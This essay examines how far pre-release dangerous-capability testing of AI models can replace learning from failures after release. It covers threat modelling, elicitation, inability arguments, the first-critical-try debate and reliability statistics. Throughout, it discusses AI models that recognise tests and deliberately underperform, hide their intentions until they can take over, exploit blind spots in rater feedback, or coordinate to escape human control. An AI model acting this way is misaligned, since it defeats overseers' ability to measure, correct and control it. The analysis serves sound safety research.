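# How far testing AI models for dangerous capabilities before release can replace learning from failures after release

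## Correcting after failure and testing before release

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into computer systems. AI developers and some governments run these tests before a model's public release. Most technologies became safe because engineers found out why they failed in use and changed the design. Some AI failures might do too much damage, or stay hidden too long, for that approach to work. Developers hope testing will let them learn about such failures before they happen. Researchers disagree about how well testing can do this, and much of the disagreement is about what can be inferred from a test result.

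In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and rolled it back within days. A developer can do this only while it controls every copy. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped prepare, points out that nobody can recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. If the model turned out to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the developer could publish a safer version the next day, but the old copies would still work and the new version could not undo an attack.

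The GPT-4o rollback is an example of a correction loop: releasing a system, seeing how it fails, finding the cause and fixing it before the next serious failure. The loop works only if someone sees the failure, the people and institutions it hits survive it, and engineers understand why it happened and fix it in time. If someone planned an attack with an open-weight model, the loop could fail even if everyone saw the attack, because no fix would reach the copies already downloaded. AI failures are also hard to explain in general. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Fixes can also be slow to take effect, because a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and changing one disrupts everything that depends on it.

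Testing before release tries to meet the first of these conditions early, so that developers see the problem before it harms anyone. After a failure, the harm itself is the evidence, but a test shows only how a model performs on an exercise, and evaluators have to infer the potential harm from that. Developers also can't tell from a worrying score alone what caused it or how to fix the problem.

### From threat scenario to release decision

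In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued for testing models before release and asked developers to establish both what a model can do and whether it is inclined to use its abilities for harm. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion, cybersecurity, self-copying and reasoning about themselves. They found early signs of dangerous capabilities but no strong ones. By then, large developers were starting to tie releases to such results. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks for managing these risks in 2025.

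A developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards in a document called a system card. Anthropic's September 2026 card for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 is a useful example of current practice because it covers every step of testing and safeguarding against chemical and biological weapons risks.

Evaluators begin with a threat scenario, which specifies who might do what harm and what stops them now. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from a Washington think tank, emphasizes what stops them. It argues that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens an obstacle that was holding a particular actor back. For example, someone who learns about uranium enrichment from a model still needs a centrifuge. Anthropic uses two scenarios. In CB-1, a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science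 degree, make and use a known kind of weapon. In CB-2, a model helps a well-resourced team develop a novel weapon by replacing a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

Evaluators can't test either scenario by acting it out, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that require some of the same skills. For CB-1, Anthropic had the model plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, answer virology questions that include images, and design DNA fragments that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening of orders. For CB-2, the model designed RNA sequences from a small set of measurements and predicted whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble. Specialists also developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with a model's help.

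The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will score badly regardless of its ability. Anthropic therefore took several of its scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards, and gave the specialists that version along with web search and research tools. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed. For the RNA task, Anthropic used the final model and gave it eight attempts, each with its own graphics processor and a two-hour limit.

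| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Bar for a notable result | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning pathogen acquisition (two tasks) | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| DNA designs that evade screening | All five criteria met for all ten pathogens by at least one method | Met for one pathogen |
| RNA prediction and design | Above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants | Exceeded |
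| Assembly of viral shells | Above a basic use of a specialised protein model | Exceeded |
| Biology experts' uplift rating (0 to 4) | None stated; 4 is a world-leading expert | Median of 2 |

The last two steps are to compare the results with a capability threshold and to decide how to respond. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model. Clearing the bars in the table does not by itself mean that a model has crossed a threshold. Mythos 5.1 cleared four of the five, including both that bear on novel weapons, but Anthropic concluded that it fell short of CB-2. This conclusion rested mostly on reports from people who had worked with the model. They said that it offered few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, occasionally misread the literature and produced laboratory plans that ignored the stated constraints.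 Anthropic did not try to determine whether the model had reached CB-1. It treated that threshold as crossed and applied the corresponding protections, including automatic filters and controls against theft of the model's weights. It also restricted access to some advanced biology capabilities, although it had not found that CB-2 required this.

So the numbers informed the decision on CB-2 but did not determine it. The human ratings were uneven, with two chemistry experts rating the model level with a knowledgeable colleague and a third giving it zero. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the successor model, released that November, was also below CB-2. But he complained that readers could not tell how high a number would have triggered the threshold, and he doubted that the method would detect a sudden change in advance.

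### The assumptions behind a clean result

A developer makes an inability argument when it claims that a model is safe because tests show it cannot do the harmful thing. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley list three assumptions that must hold before a developer can conclude that a model lacks a capability it did not show in tests.

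The argument is that if the model could cause the harm, it could do the proxy task, and if it could do the proxy task, it would have done it under test. It did not, so it cannot cause the harm. The first premise requires proxy validity, meaning that success at the proxy is *necessary* for success at the real thing. The second premise, that ability will show up in performance, requires adequate elicitation. The argument also has to hold for every route to harm, so threat modelling must have left none out.

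Anthropic's own caveats show how each link can fail. It doubts that its DNA test is a good proxy, because the automatic grading may reject some designs that would work and pass some that would not yield a functioning virus. The results, failure on nine pathogens and success on one, are therefore weak grounds for either reassurance or alarm. On elicitation, Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses it counted as evidence against CB-2 were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version that the specialists used. It saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion, with modestly less confidence.

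The assumptions are much more demanding for harm that a model might do on its own initiative than for misuse by people. To rule out misuse, evaluators need only get as much out of a model as any attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators may be able to do this if they can work with versions that lack safety training and train them further, while the public gets only monitored access. Evaluators lose that advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, and they may not have it against a state with large resources. To rule out harm that a model might do on its own initiative, evaluators would have to find the true limit of its abilities, including methods that no human would think of. The model might also recognise the test and deliberately do badly.

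*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a companion paper, argues that evaluations can prove a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A model that fails a test might pass with better tools, further training or a new way of prompting. If it falls just short on every component of a dangerous task, it might pick up what it lacks from material in the prompt.

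Their severe remedy is to stop developing high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. One can accept the list of assumptions without accepting this remedy. When a long and skilled search fails to find a dangerous ability, the model is less likely to have it, even though the search doesn't prove its absence. A developer also need not rely solely on the model's inability to cause harm. For example, Anthropic's treatment of CB-1 relies on safeguards, so it would still hold if the model were more capable than the tests suggested. This approach is of little use against harms that the safeguards do not cover.

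### From "no precursor yet" to "no danger soon"

Some models might be dangerous before release, because someone could steal them or because they could act on their own while the developer uses them internally. Developers would need to know about the danger before finishing such a model, but they cannot test a model that does not exist yet. They therefore look for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one and provide early warning. For instance, a model will probably be able to write simple programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door.

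Barnett and Thiergart find seven assumptions in this procedure. Three carry over from the testing of existing models: evaluators must have thought of the relevant threats, chosen valid proxies and elicited the abilities in full, this time for the precursors. The other four concern the future:

- The precursor has to be necessary, so that the dangerous ability cannot arrive without it.
- The gap between the two has to be wide enough, and the tests frequent enough, for someone to notice and stop.
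- Evaluators have to track everything that makes models more capable.
- Their forecasts from all this have to be accurate.

They regard tracking inputs as the most attainable, provided that developers report honestly. Tracking them by training computation alone has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra computation during use, so a model's effective abilities can rise after evaluators have finished. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that there was no track record of accurate forecasts, and that dangerous models might arrive after too few generations to build one.

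The gap is the most vulnerable of the seven. In the companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways it could fail. The interval between tests may be longer than the gap between the precursor ability and the dangerous one, so the warning comes too late. Or a common cause may raise both abilities at once, leaving no warning period. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges this possibility, listing among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

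Mythos 5.1 passed both the RNA and viral-shell tests, which Anthropic describes as early indicators of design ability, "necessary but insufficient". Some precursors of the danger from novel weapons have therefore already appeared, and evaluators now have to estimate how far off that danger is. No test in the set measures this directly. Anthropic relies instead on the specialists' opinion of what the model still does badly.

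### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Tests can err in either direction. Barnett and Thiergart worry almost entirely about dangers that tests miss, but the problem Bengio and colleagues raise most often is that tests overstate what models can do. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human effort before a real project could use it.

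The report traces the gap to three limitations. Many tests do not measure what their makers say they measure. A multiple-choice format, for example, lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Scores also fail to predict how models behave in use. Researchers who trained language models to sound warm found them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Finally, testers cannot foresee every way a model can fail. After safety training, a model that refused a harmful request could comply when someone put the same request in the past tense.

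These cases affect a developer's beliefs differently. If nobody thought to try the past tense, there was no warning because nothing was measured. There is also no warning when evaluators look for a precursor and find nothing because it will appear only when the danger does. Evaluators did measure the warm models, but the results pointed in the wrong direction, so the warning was misleading. A misleading warning can also be a false alarm, as when the DNA test passes a design that would never produce a virus.

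A developer that gets no warning of a danger has learned nothing new about it, and may still choose to be careful by limiting access or closely monitoring how people use the model. A misleadingly good test result gives the developer a reason to relax those precautions. Wider and more frequent testing helps when warnings are absent, but much less when results are misleading, because repeating a misleading test makes developers more confident in the wrong conclusion. To find such errors, evaluators have to check the test against a different kind of evidence, such as trials with human participants or records of what the model did in actual use.

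## Arguments over whether there will be failures to learn from

How much developers can learn from failures after release depends on whether minor failures come well before catastrophic ones. If they do, developers can study them, and testing before release only has to supplement that experience. If a catastrophe could come first, developers have to rely almost entirely on testing to prevent it. Nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe, so both sides argue mostly from analogies and from how they expect AI to develop.

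### How the correction loop could break

Researchers call an AI system aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people will probably solve alignment wherever they can see what goes wrong and keep trying, so most of the remaining danger lies in cases where that process fails. Wentworth wants researchers to concentrate on those cases. This advice doesn't include an estimate of how likely the process is to fail, so someone who expects it to work can accept the advice too.

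A sudden jump in ability could prevent people from learning from failures, because the new system's first serious failure might leave no survivors. Testing before release would help if the jump happened during training and evaluators examined the finished model before anyone relied on it. Tests of the previous model would not have revealed the jump. A search for precursor capabilities would not have revealed it either if the weaker ability and the dangerous one arrived together.

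A model might also behave well after release to mislead the people watching it, leaving them no visible failure to learn from. Tests of behaviour before release have the same weakness, since they too record only what the model does when watched. Tests of ability partly address this, because a model that cannot do the harmful thing is safe whatever its goals, but a deceptive model could fail such a test on purpose.

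Wentworth spends more time on a simpler problem, which does not require a cunning model. In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a management dashboard. They stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, works in much the same way. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent. This fixes some problems that raters notice, but it also favours problems they systematically overlook, even in a weak model.

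Large organisations often hide problems from themselves, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that this is because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology. In saying so, Wentworth concedes that people often recover from hidden problems, though usually after a disaster, so the argument depends on AI raising the stakes. Testing before release can expose such problems as long as developers keep the tests separate from training. If they train a model until it passes, the test becomes another way of hiding problems from themselves.

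Sometimes a problem would be easy to find, but nobody thinks to ask about it. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and shares the plans online. They never ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Asking would have revealed that it could, but nothing in the request prompted the model to mention it. Testing could help a lot here, because a single question would have been enough and evaluators who start from threat scenarios are supposed to ask such questions. But this still depends on the assumption, which Barnett and Thiergart identified, that threat modelling has covered every route to harm.

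Asking an AI which questions to ask may not solve this. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulphur. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another that the process is a ritual that lets people see distant places. The lord lacks the background to tell which is right, and could find out only by mixing explosives himself. Choosing human experts is similarly difficult, because people outside a field are bad at telling good practitioners from poor ones. That matters for assessments that rely mostly on specialists' opinions, as Anthropic's assessment of novel weapons did.

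Wentworth uses leaded petrol as an example of harm that appears too slowly for people to learn from it in time. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory trial would have had to run for decades, at large scale, to reveal the damage to people's health. A few weeks of testing before release would not solve this problem. Governments did eventually phase out leaded petrol, so people can correct slow harms if they survive them and can still reverse course. Wentworth does not think a slow decline is an especially likely route to extinction, but argues that the conditions for a sudden disaster could build up unnoticed.

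Wentworth thinks these difficulties rule out reaching a safe and powerful AI by trial and error. Max Harms also expects that approach to fail, but doubts that anyone can know it will. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Harms imagines an extremely careful project to build an AI that accepts correction. He guesses a 25% chance that capability jumps prove fatal, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what to aim for. If the obstacles are independent, the project's chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Several obstacles that a project might survive individually can therefore make success unlikely overall.

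The two also disagree about what tests can reveal. Harms compares an AI to an algebra student, who gives some evidence of understanding with each harder problem solved without help. Wentworth replied that people who measure something easy as a stand-in for something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related and would do better to ignore the measurement. This objection is more convincing about goals than about abilities. A student can pretend to enjoy algebra but will struggle to fake a run of correct answers without understanding it. Dangerous-capability evaluations mostly measure abilities, so the objection applies less to them, except where a model might hide what it can do.

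### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version of the pessimistic argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). In the central passage, which Joe Carlsmith quotes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. His examples of such an AI include one that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. People can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but not from an error that kills them. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas were right.

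In May 2026 Yudkowsky restated the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI vastly smarter than humans). He argues that people can safely experiment only on systems that could not kill everyone if the experiment went wrong, so a theory of how to control a more dangerous system has to hold in conditions where nobody has tested it. The more dangerous system also has different incentives, because it might succeed if it turned on people, whereas a weaker one that reasoned correctly would expect to fail. Yudkowsky compares testing the weaker system to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they would steal a billion.

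The essay's longest example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French commanders had learned from the First World War, and the forts would have served them well in it. They expected an attack through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, and probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. German forces came through quickly and France fell before it could use what it had learned. (Yudkowsky also discusses Viking 1 and Mars Observer, two Mars probes that NASA lost to faults it had not foreseen.)

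Yudkowsky uses the example of the Maginot Line to argue against people who expect AI to improve gradually. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France still did not have time to rebuild its defences. Most individual errors are harmless, but that doesn't guarantee a chance to recover from a serious one. A shoe company can redesign a bad shoe many times, but it usually doesn't get a second chance if it runs out of money.

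Yudkowsky accepts that earlier experience helps, and denies ever proposing to align AI by pure theory. He claims that people may not learn enough beforehand. His analogies show that serious preparation can fail, but not how often it does. As one commenter pointed out, Germany also had only one attempt at its plan, and the plan worked. To conclude that failure is likely, Yudkowsky must also assume that superintelligence will differ more from anything developers can safely test than spaceflight differs from a ground test. He treats this as obvious. His main support for it is that researchers understand current AI models far less well than NASA understood physics.

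### What the critics accept

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accused Yudkowsky of equivocating between saying that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and saying that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second. He argued that researchers could, for example, build small models of alignment failures and study in advance how an AI might change its behaviour to deceive its developers.

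Christiano also doubted that a dangerous AI would conceal its abilities until it was ready to act. Developers constantly train models to do impressive things, and that training works against any model that holds back. An AI able to design molecular machines would therefore have predecessors that had visibly done something slightly less impressive. This is a good reason to expect early signs of abilities that developers reward, but a weaker one for abilities useful mainly for doing harm, which developers may test for but have no reason to train.

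Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky less than it appears, because he thinks people could fail to use what they learn. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. Christiano concluded that this makes the problem much harder for institutions but has a smaller effect on the science.

In a comment on Christiano's post, Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student, added that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to learn. For this to help, developers have to catch the clumsy attempts and find their cause, since just training away the visible attempts could hide the problem in the way Wentworth describes. Clumsy deceivers also have to resemble competent ones enough for the same remedies to work on both.

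Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked whether there has to be a first critical try at all. An action counts as a critical try if it would be disastrous should some assumption prove false. Sipping from a bottle of water is one, because the water could have been poisoned. An action can therefore be a critical try however unlikely it is to fail. People also sometimes succeed at hard things on the first attempt, as with the Moon landing, by practising in similar conditions where less is at stake. Carlsmith suggests that the worry about AI depends on the further claim that developers cannot practise in this way, which has to be argued for separately.

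Carlsmith connects the idea to a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly an AI's ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. People are safe until AI has such an advantage because it cannot take over, but after that their safety depends on it not trying. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage and considers how far people could prevent each one without giving up superhuman AI altogether.

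| Kind of advantage | What would be enough to disempower humanity | Prospects of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent acting without help from others | Possible if the rest of the world stays powerful enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | Several agents working together | Harder, because people will probably need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents seeking power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting communication between agents would not be enough |
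| Long-term correlation | Several agents seeking power over a longer period, without coordinating | Easier than for a short period, because people have more time to respond to each case |

Coordination between AI agents is a problem because people may rely on some agents for protection from others. If it takes a superintelligent AI to stop a superintelligent hacker, and another to supervise AI assistants, agents will collectively hold more and more of the power that protects people from any one of them. Carlsmith suggests using defences that are not agents where possible, and making it hard for agents to coordinate. Even without coordination, a war or natural disaster could give many agents a reason to seize power at the same time. If two agents escape human control six months apart, people may contain the first before they have to deal with the second, but a gap of a few days might be too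 short.

Preventing any single AI from gaining the power to take over alone would let people keep learning from failures in one important case, since a lone AI's attempt would fail and people could study it. But Carlsmith also points out that when disaster is avoided only because an AI *cannot* do something, relying on that inability is a critical try, one that people must get right the first time. The inability argument relies on AIs in this way, so if a test wrongly clears a sufficiently dangerous model, the developer may discover the mistake too late to correct it.

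### How far lessons transfer

When Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, collected the remarks by Christiano, Marks and Carlsmith as examples of people answering a claim that Yudkowsky had not made. Another participant illustrated the distinction in the comments by saying that whether a painter makes money from selling paintings is a different question from whether the painter makes enough to pay the rent.

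Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research replied that the critics seemed to accept that there would be a first critical try. In Greenblatt's view, the real disagreement is over how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, and the essay offers nothing to settle this. Marks agreed, and set out a position that does not depend on whether anyone had misread Yudkowsky. In this position, each level of capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and work with less capable AI beforehand can substantially change that probability. The size of the change depends on how long developers have, how well they use the time and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

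Another commenter drew on forecasting research, which suggests that few events are so unusual that forecasters can learn nothing from similar cases. On this view, anyone who says that one future step will differ fundamentally from all earlier steps has to explain why.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offered a synthesis in which "first" and "critical" are separate matters of degree. A try is more of a first the more it differs from everything before it, and more critical the worse its failure would be. Putting a rocket into orbit when nothing has left the atmosphere before is very much a first, while flying a new crew in a capsule identical to ten that returned safely is hardly one. Kokotajlo writes that a powerful AI might differ from its predecessors by having a new training process, by recognising tests and behaving differently in them, or by changing its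 goals after encountering new ideas while it works.

Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI would help to build the next. Even a moderate risk on each try would add up. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of getting through two would be (2/3)², or 4/9, so failure would already be more likely than success. Kokotajlo's own estimate is higher, an 80% or 90% chance that companies lose control if they race one another as planned. That estimate is a judgement based on commercial pressure, secrecy and poor understanding of how AI works, rather than a result of the calculation.

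According to the synthesis, realistic tests can give developers relevant experience before a later try, provided that the model does not recognise them as tests. Monitoring and backup defences can make that try less critical by leaving people able to respond if it fails. A developer that relies on testing alone lacks this second protection.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment relies heavily on lessons from one model applying to the next. The company releases successive models gradually so that it and society can learn from real use. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that OpenAI adopted the policy after changing its view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work as well as they can. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, so it treated early systems with more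 caution than their abilities seemed to require, and at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Release reveals how people misuse a model and gives society time to adapt.

The argument depends on the next system resembling the current one. OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms". It also accepts that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits. In that case, the company might test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model developed instead of the model.

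After limited internal use of a model exposed behaviour that its tests had missed, OpenAI argued in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that test conditions never perfectly match actual use. It concluded that developers should combine testing with limited, closely monitored deployment, keep the ability to pause or roll back, and turn the failures they find into new tests. Testing then becomes part of the process of learning from failures, but that process still requires the initial failures to be small. OpenAI acknowledged that the failures its tests miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer tasks.

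In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak argues that small failures are likely to come first. He reasons that models' abilities and responsibilities grow continuously, and that a tendency to pursue hidden goals would also change gradually from one generation to the next. For a catastrophe to come without warning, models would have to hide that tendency perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks it more likely that people would see failures of growing size, though they might explain them away and miss every chance to learn from them.

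Yudkowsky replied that gradual change does not remove the gap between failures that people can observe and failures that kill the observers. Another reply to Barak describes a case in which researchers would see few failures before a takeover. Suppose models can reliably hide their intentions once they reach capability level *X*, but cannot take over until a much higher level, *Y*. Researchers can catch and study deceptive models only below *X*, and what they learn has to keep working up to *Y*. The models they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they were bad at hiding. Barak's argument is stronger if some models act before they are likely to succeed. For instance, a model with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected a more capable rival to arrive soon.

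According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had a different objection to the 2025 statement: he thought it subtly pushed the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This matters most when test results are ambiguous, because if developers treat release as the normal way to learn, uncertainty about a model becomes a reason to release it.

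Critics also doubt that the policy works for models near the highest capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" threshold for models that can fully automate AI research and so improve themselves. OpenAI says it would halt further development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model just below the threshold could already do almost all AI research, and the critics doubt that anyone could safely discover its faults by watching it fail. Restricting the model to internal use would not remove the danger, because it could do AI research inside the company. The case for the policy is stronger for models whose worst likely failure is one that OpenAI could notice and reverse. Identifying those models requires judging their abilities before anyone uses them, which requires some form of testing.

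### What would favour each side

The most direct confirmation of Yudkowsky's view would be the catastrophe itself, so useful evidence has to come from smaller changes between generations of models. Low rates of observed misbehaviour do not show which side is right, because the rates would fall if developers were solving the problem and also if models were getting better at hiding their misbehaviour.

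Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change the pessimists' expectations. One commenter said that either of two things would change them substantially, though probably not the overall conclusion. The first was nearly perfect behaviour on tasks within models' abilities, with practically no lying in their written reasoning, no deleting of users' code and no improper refusals. The second was a full explanation of how a small version of GPT-2 works. Models could behave well while hiding something, whereas an explanation of a model's workings would give researchers a way to check it.

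Barak and OpenAI's view would gain support if developers repeatedly predicted a stronger model's faults from a weaker one's, and if remedies developed on the weaker model worked on the stronger one without further adjustment. It would also gain support if severe failures had recognisable minor versions in earlier models, especially if researchers found these using methods that did not rely on the model's cooperation. Yudkowsky's side would gain support if a safety method worked for several generations and then failed abruptly, or if a serious failure appeared with no milder version in earlier records. The strongest evidence would be a model that behaved well when it had no prospect of getting away with harm, and badly once it judged that it could.

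## Statistics: what a clean test result can establish

The arguments so far concern what developers can learn from one generation of AI about the next. This section covers the narrower question of how much they can conclude about a single model when they test it and nothing goes wrong. Much of the answer is simple arithmetic, which researchers studying the software in aircraft and nuclear plants worked out decades ago.

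### How rare a failure a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and each conversation is an independent draw from the same population. The probability that *n* conversations all go well is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians set the upper bound on *p* at the value that would give a clean run of that length a 5% probability. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, cites Clopper and Pearson's 1934 work on bounds of this kind.

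After a million test conversations without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A rate just under that would still produce nearly 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. The true number might also be zero, and the developer can't tell from the test which it is. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million trials. The developer would need about 30 million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

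For a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, this may be good enough, because the developer can survive some thousands of failures and fix the cause. Far more testing is needed when a single failure would be a catastrophe. To show with 95% confidence that *N* uses of a model carry at most a 5% chance of any failure, a developer has to show that the failure rate is below roughly 0.05/*N*. This takes 3 ÷ (0.05/*N*), or 60*N*, clean trials, which is sixty times the number of times people will ever use the model.

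Even the 3/*n* bound is too low if the trials aren't independent. A developer that runs each of 1,000 prompts 1,000 times has a million conversations, but if failures depend mainly on the prompt, the bound for untried prompts is closer to 3/1,000. The bound also depends on noticing every failure. If an automated grader catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

### What safety engineers concluded

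A commonly quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate. They noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems.

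Copies of a language model are much cheaper to run than copies of a flight computer, so AI developers can do far more testing. Butler and Finelli considered a similar advantage. Their figure of 1.14 million years was for a system receiving ten inputs a second. If a system received one input a day and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, the same demonstration would take 1.3 years. Testers can also run popular language models quickly, but this helps less because the public runs them in enormous numbers too.

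Even if testers fix each bug they find, testing takes too long to reach the reliability that life-critical software needs. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers repeatedly debugged several programs. One program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as the researchers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

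The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained these diminishing returns in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, which leaves those that rarely do. In data from a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time afterwards. Both problems limit learning from failures after release as well as testing before it.

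Littlewood and Strigini also considered a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. They first assumed an observer who thinks every possible failure rate is equally plausible beforehand. For this observer, the chance that the program will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After a thousand hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another thousand without one. The same formula applies to conversations, so a million clean ones give about a 0.1% chance that the next billion will all be clean.

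Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this starting point is rather unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. So they considered an observer with prior beliefs who tests a program for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have given the program a 46% chance of lasting that long, which the test raises to 50%. Nearly all the confidence comes from what the observer believed before the test, and they doubted that software developers could usually justify such a strong prior belief.

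A good track record is one possible source. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, and the observer had no idea beforehand how reliable it was, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this formula, a developer whose testing has correctly cleared ten models in a row has an 11/12 chance of being right about the eleventh, which leaves about an 8% chance of a mistake. The formula also assumes that the eleventh model is the same kind of case as the first ten, and Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether it is.

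Certification bodies have generally accepted this problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but its guidance says that testing can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini described how to work around this by designing the software's surroundings so that nobody depends on the software being that reliable. British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate backups.

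Safeguards around an AI model can do the same job if they do not fail together with the model. Littlewood and Strigini reported experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* states the limit more formally for a system that fails only when all its components fail. If testers can assume nothing about how those failures are related, testing the components separately gains them nothing over testing the whole system.

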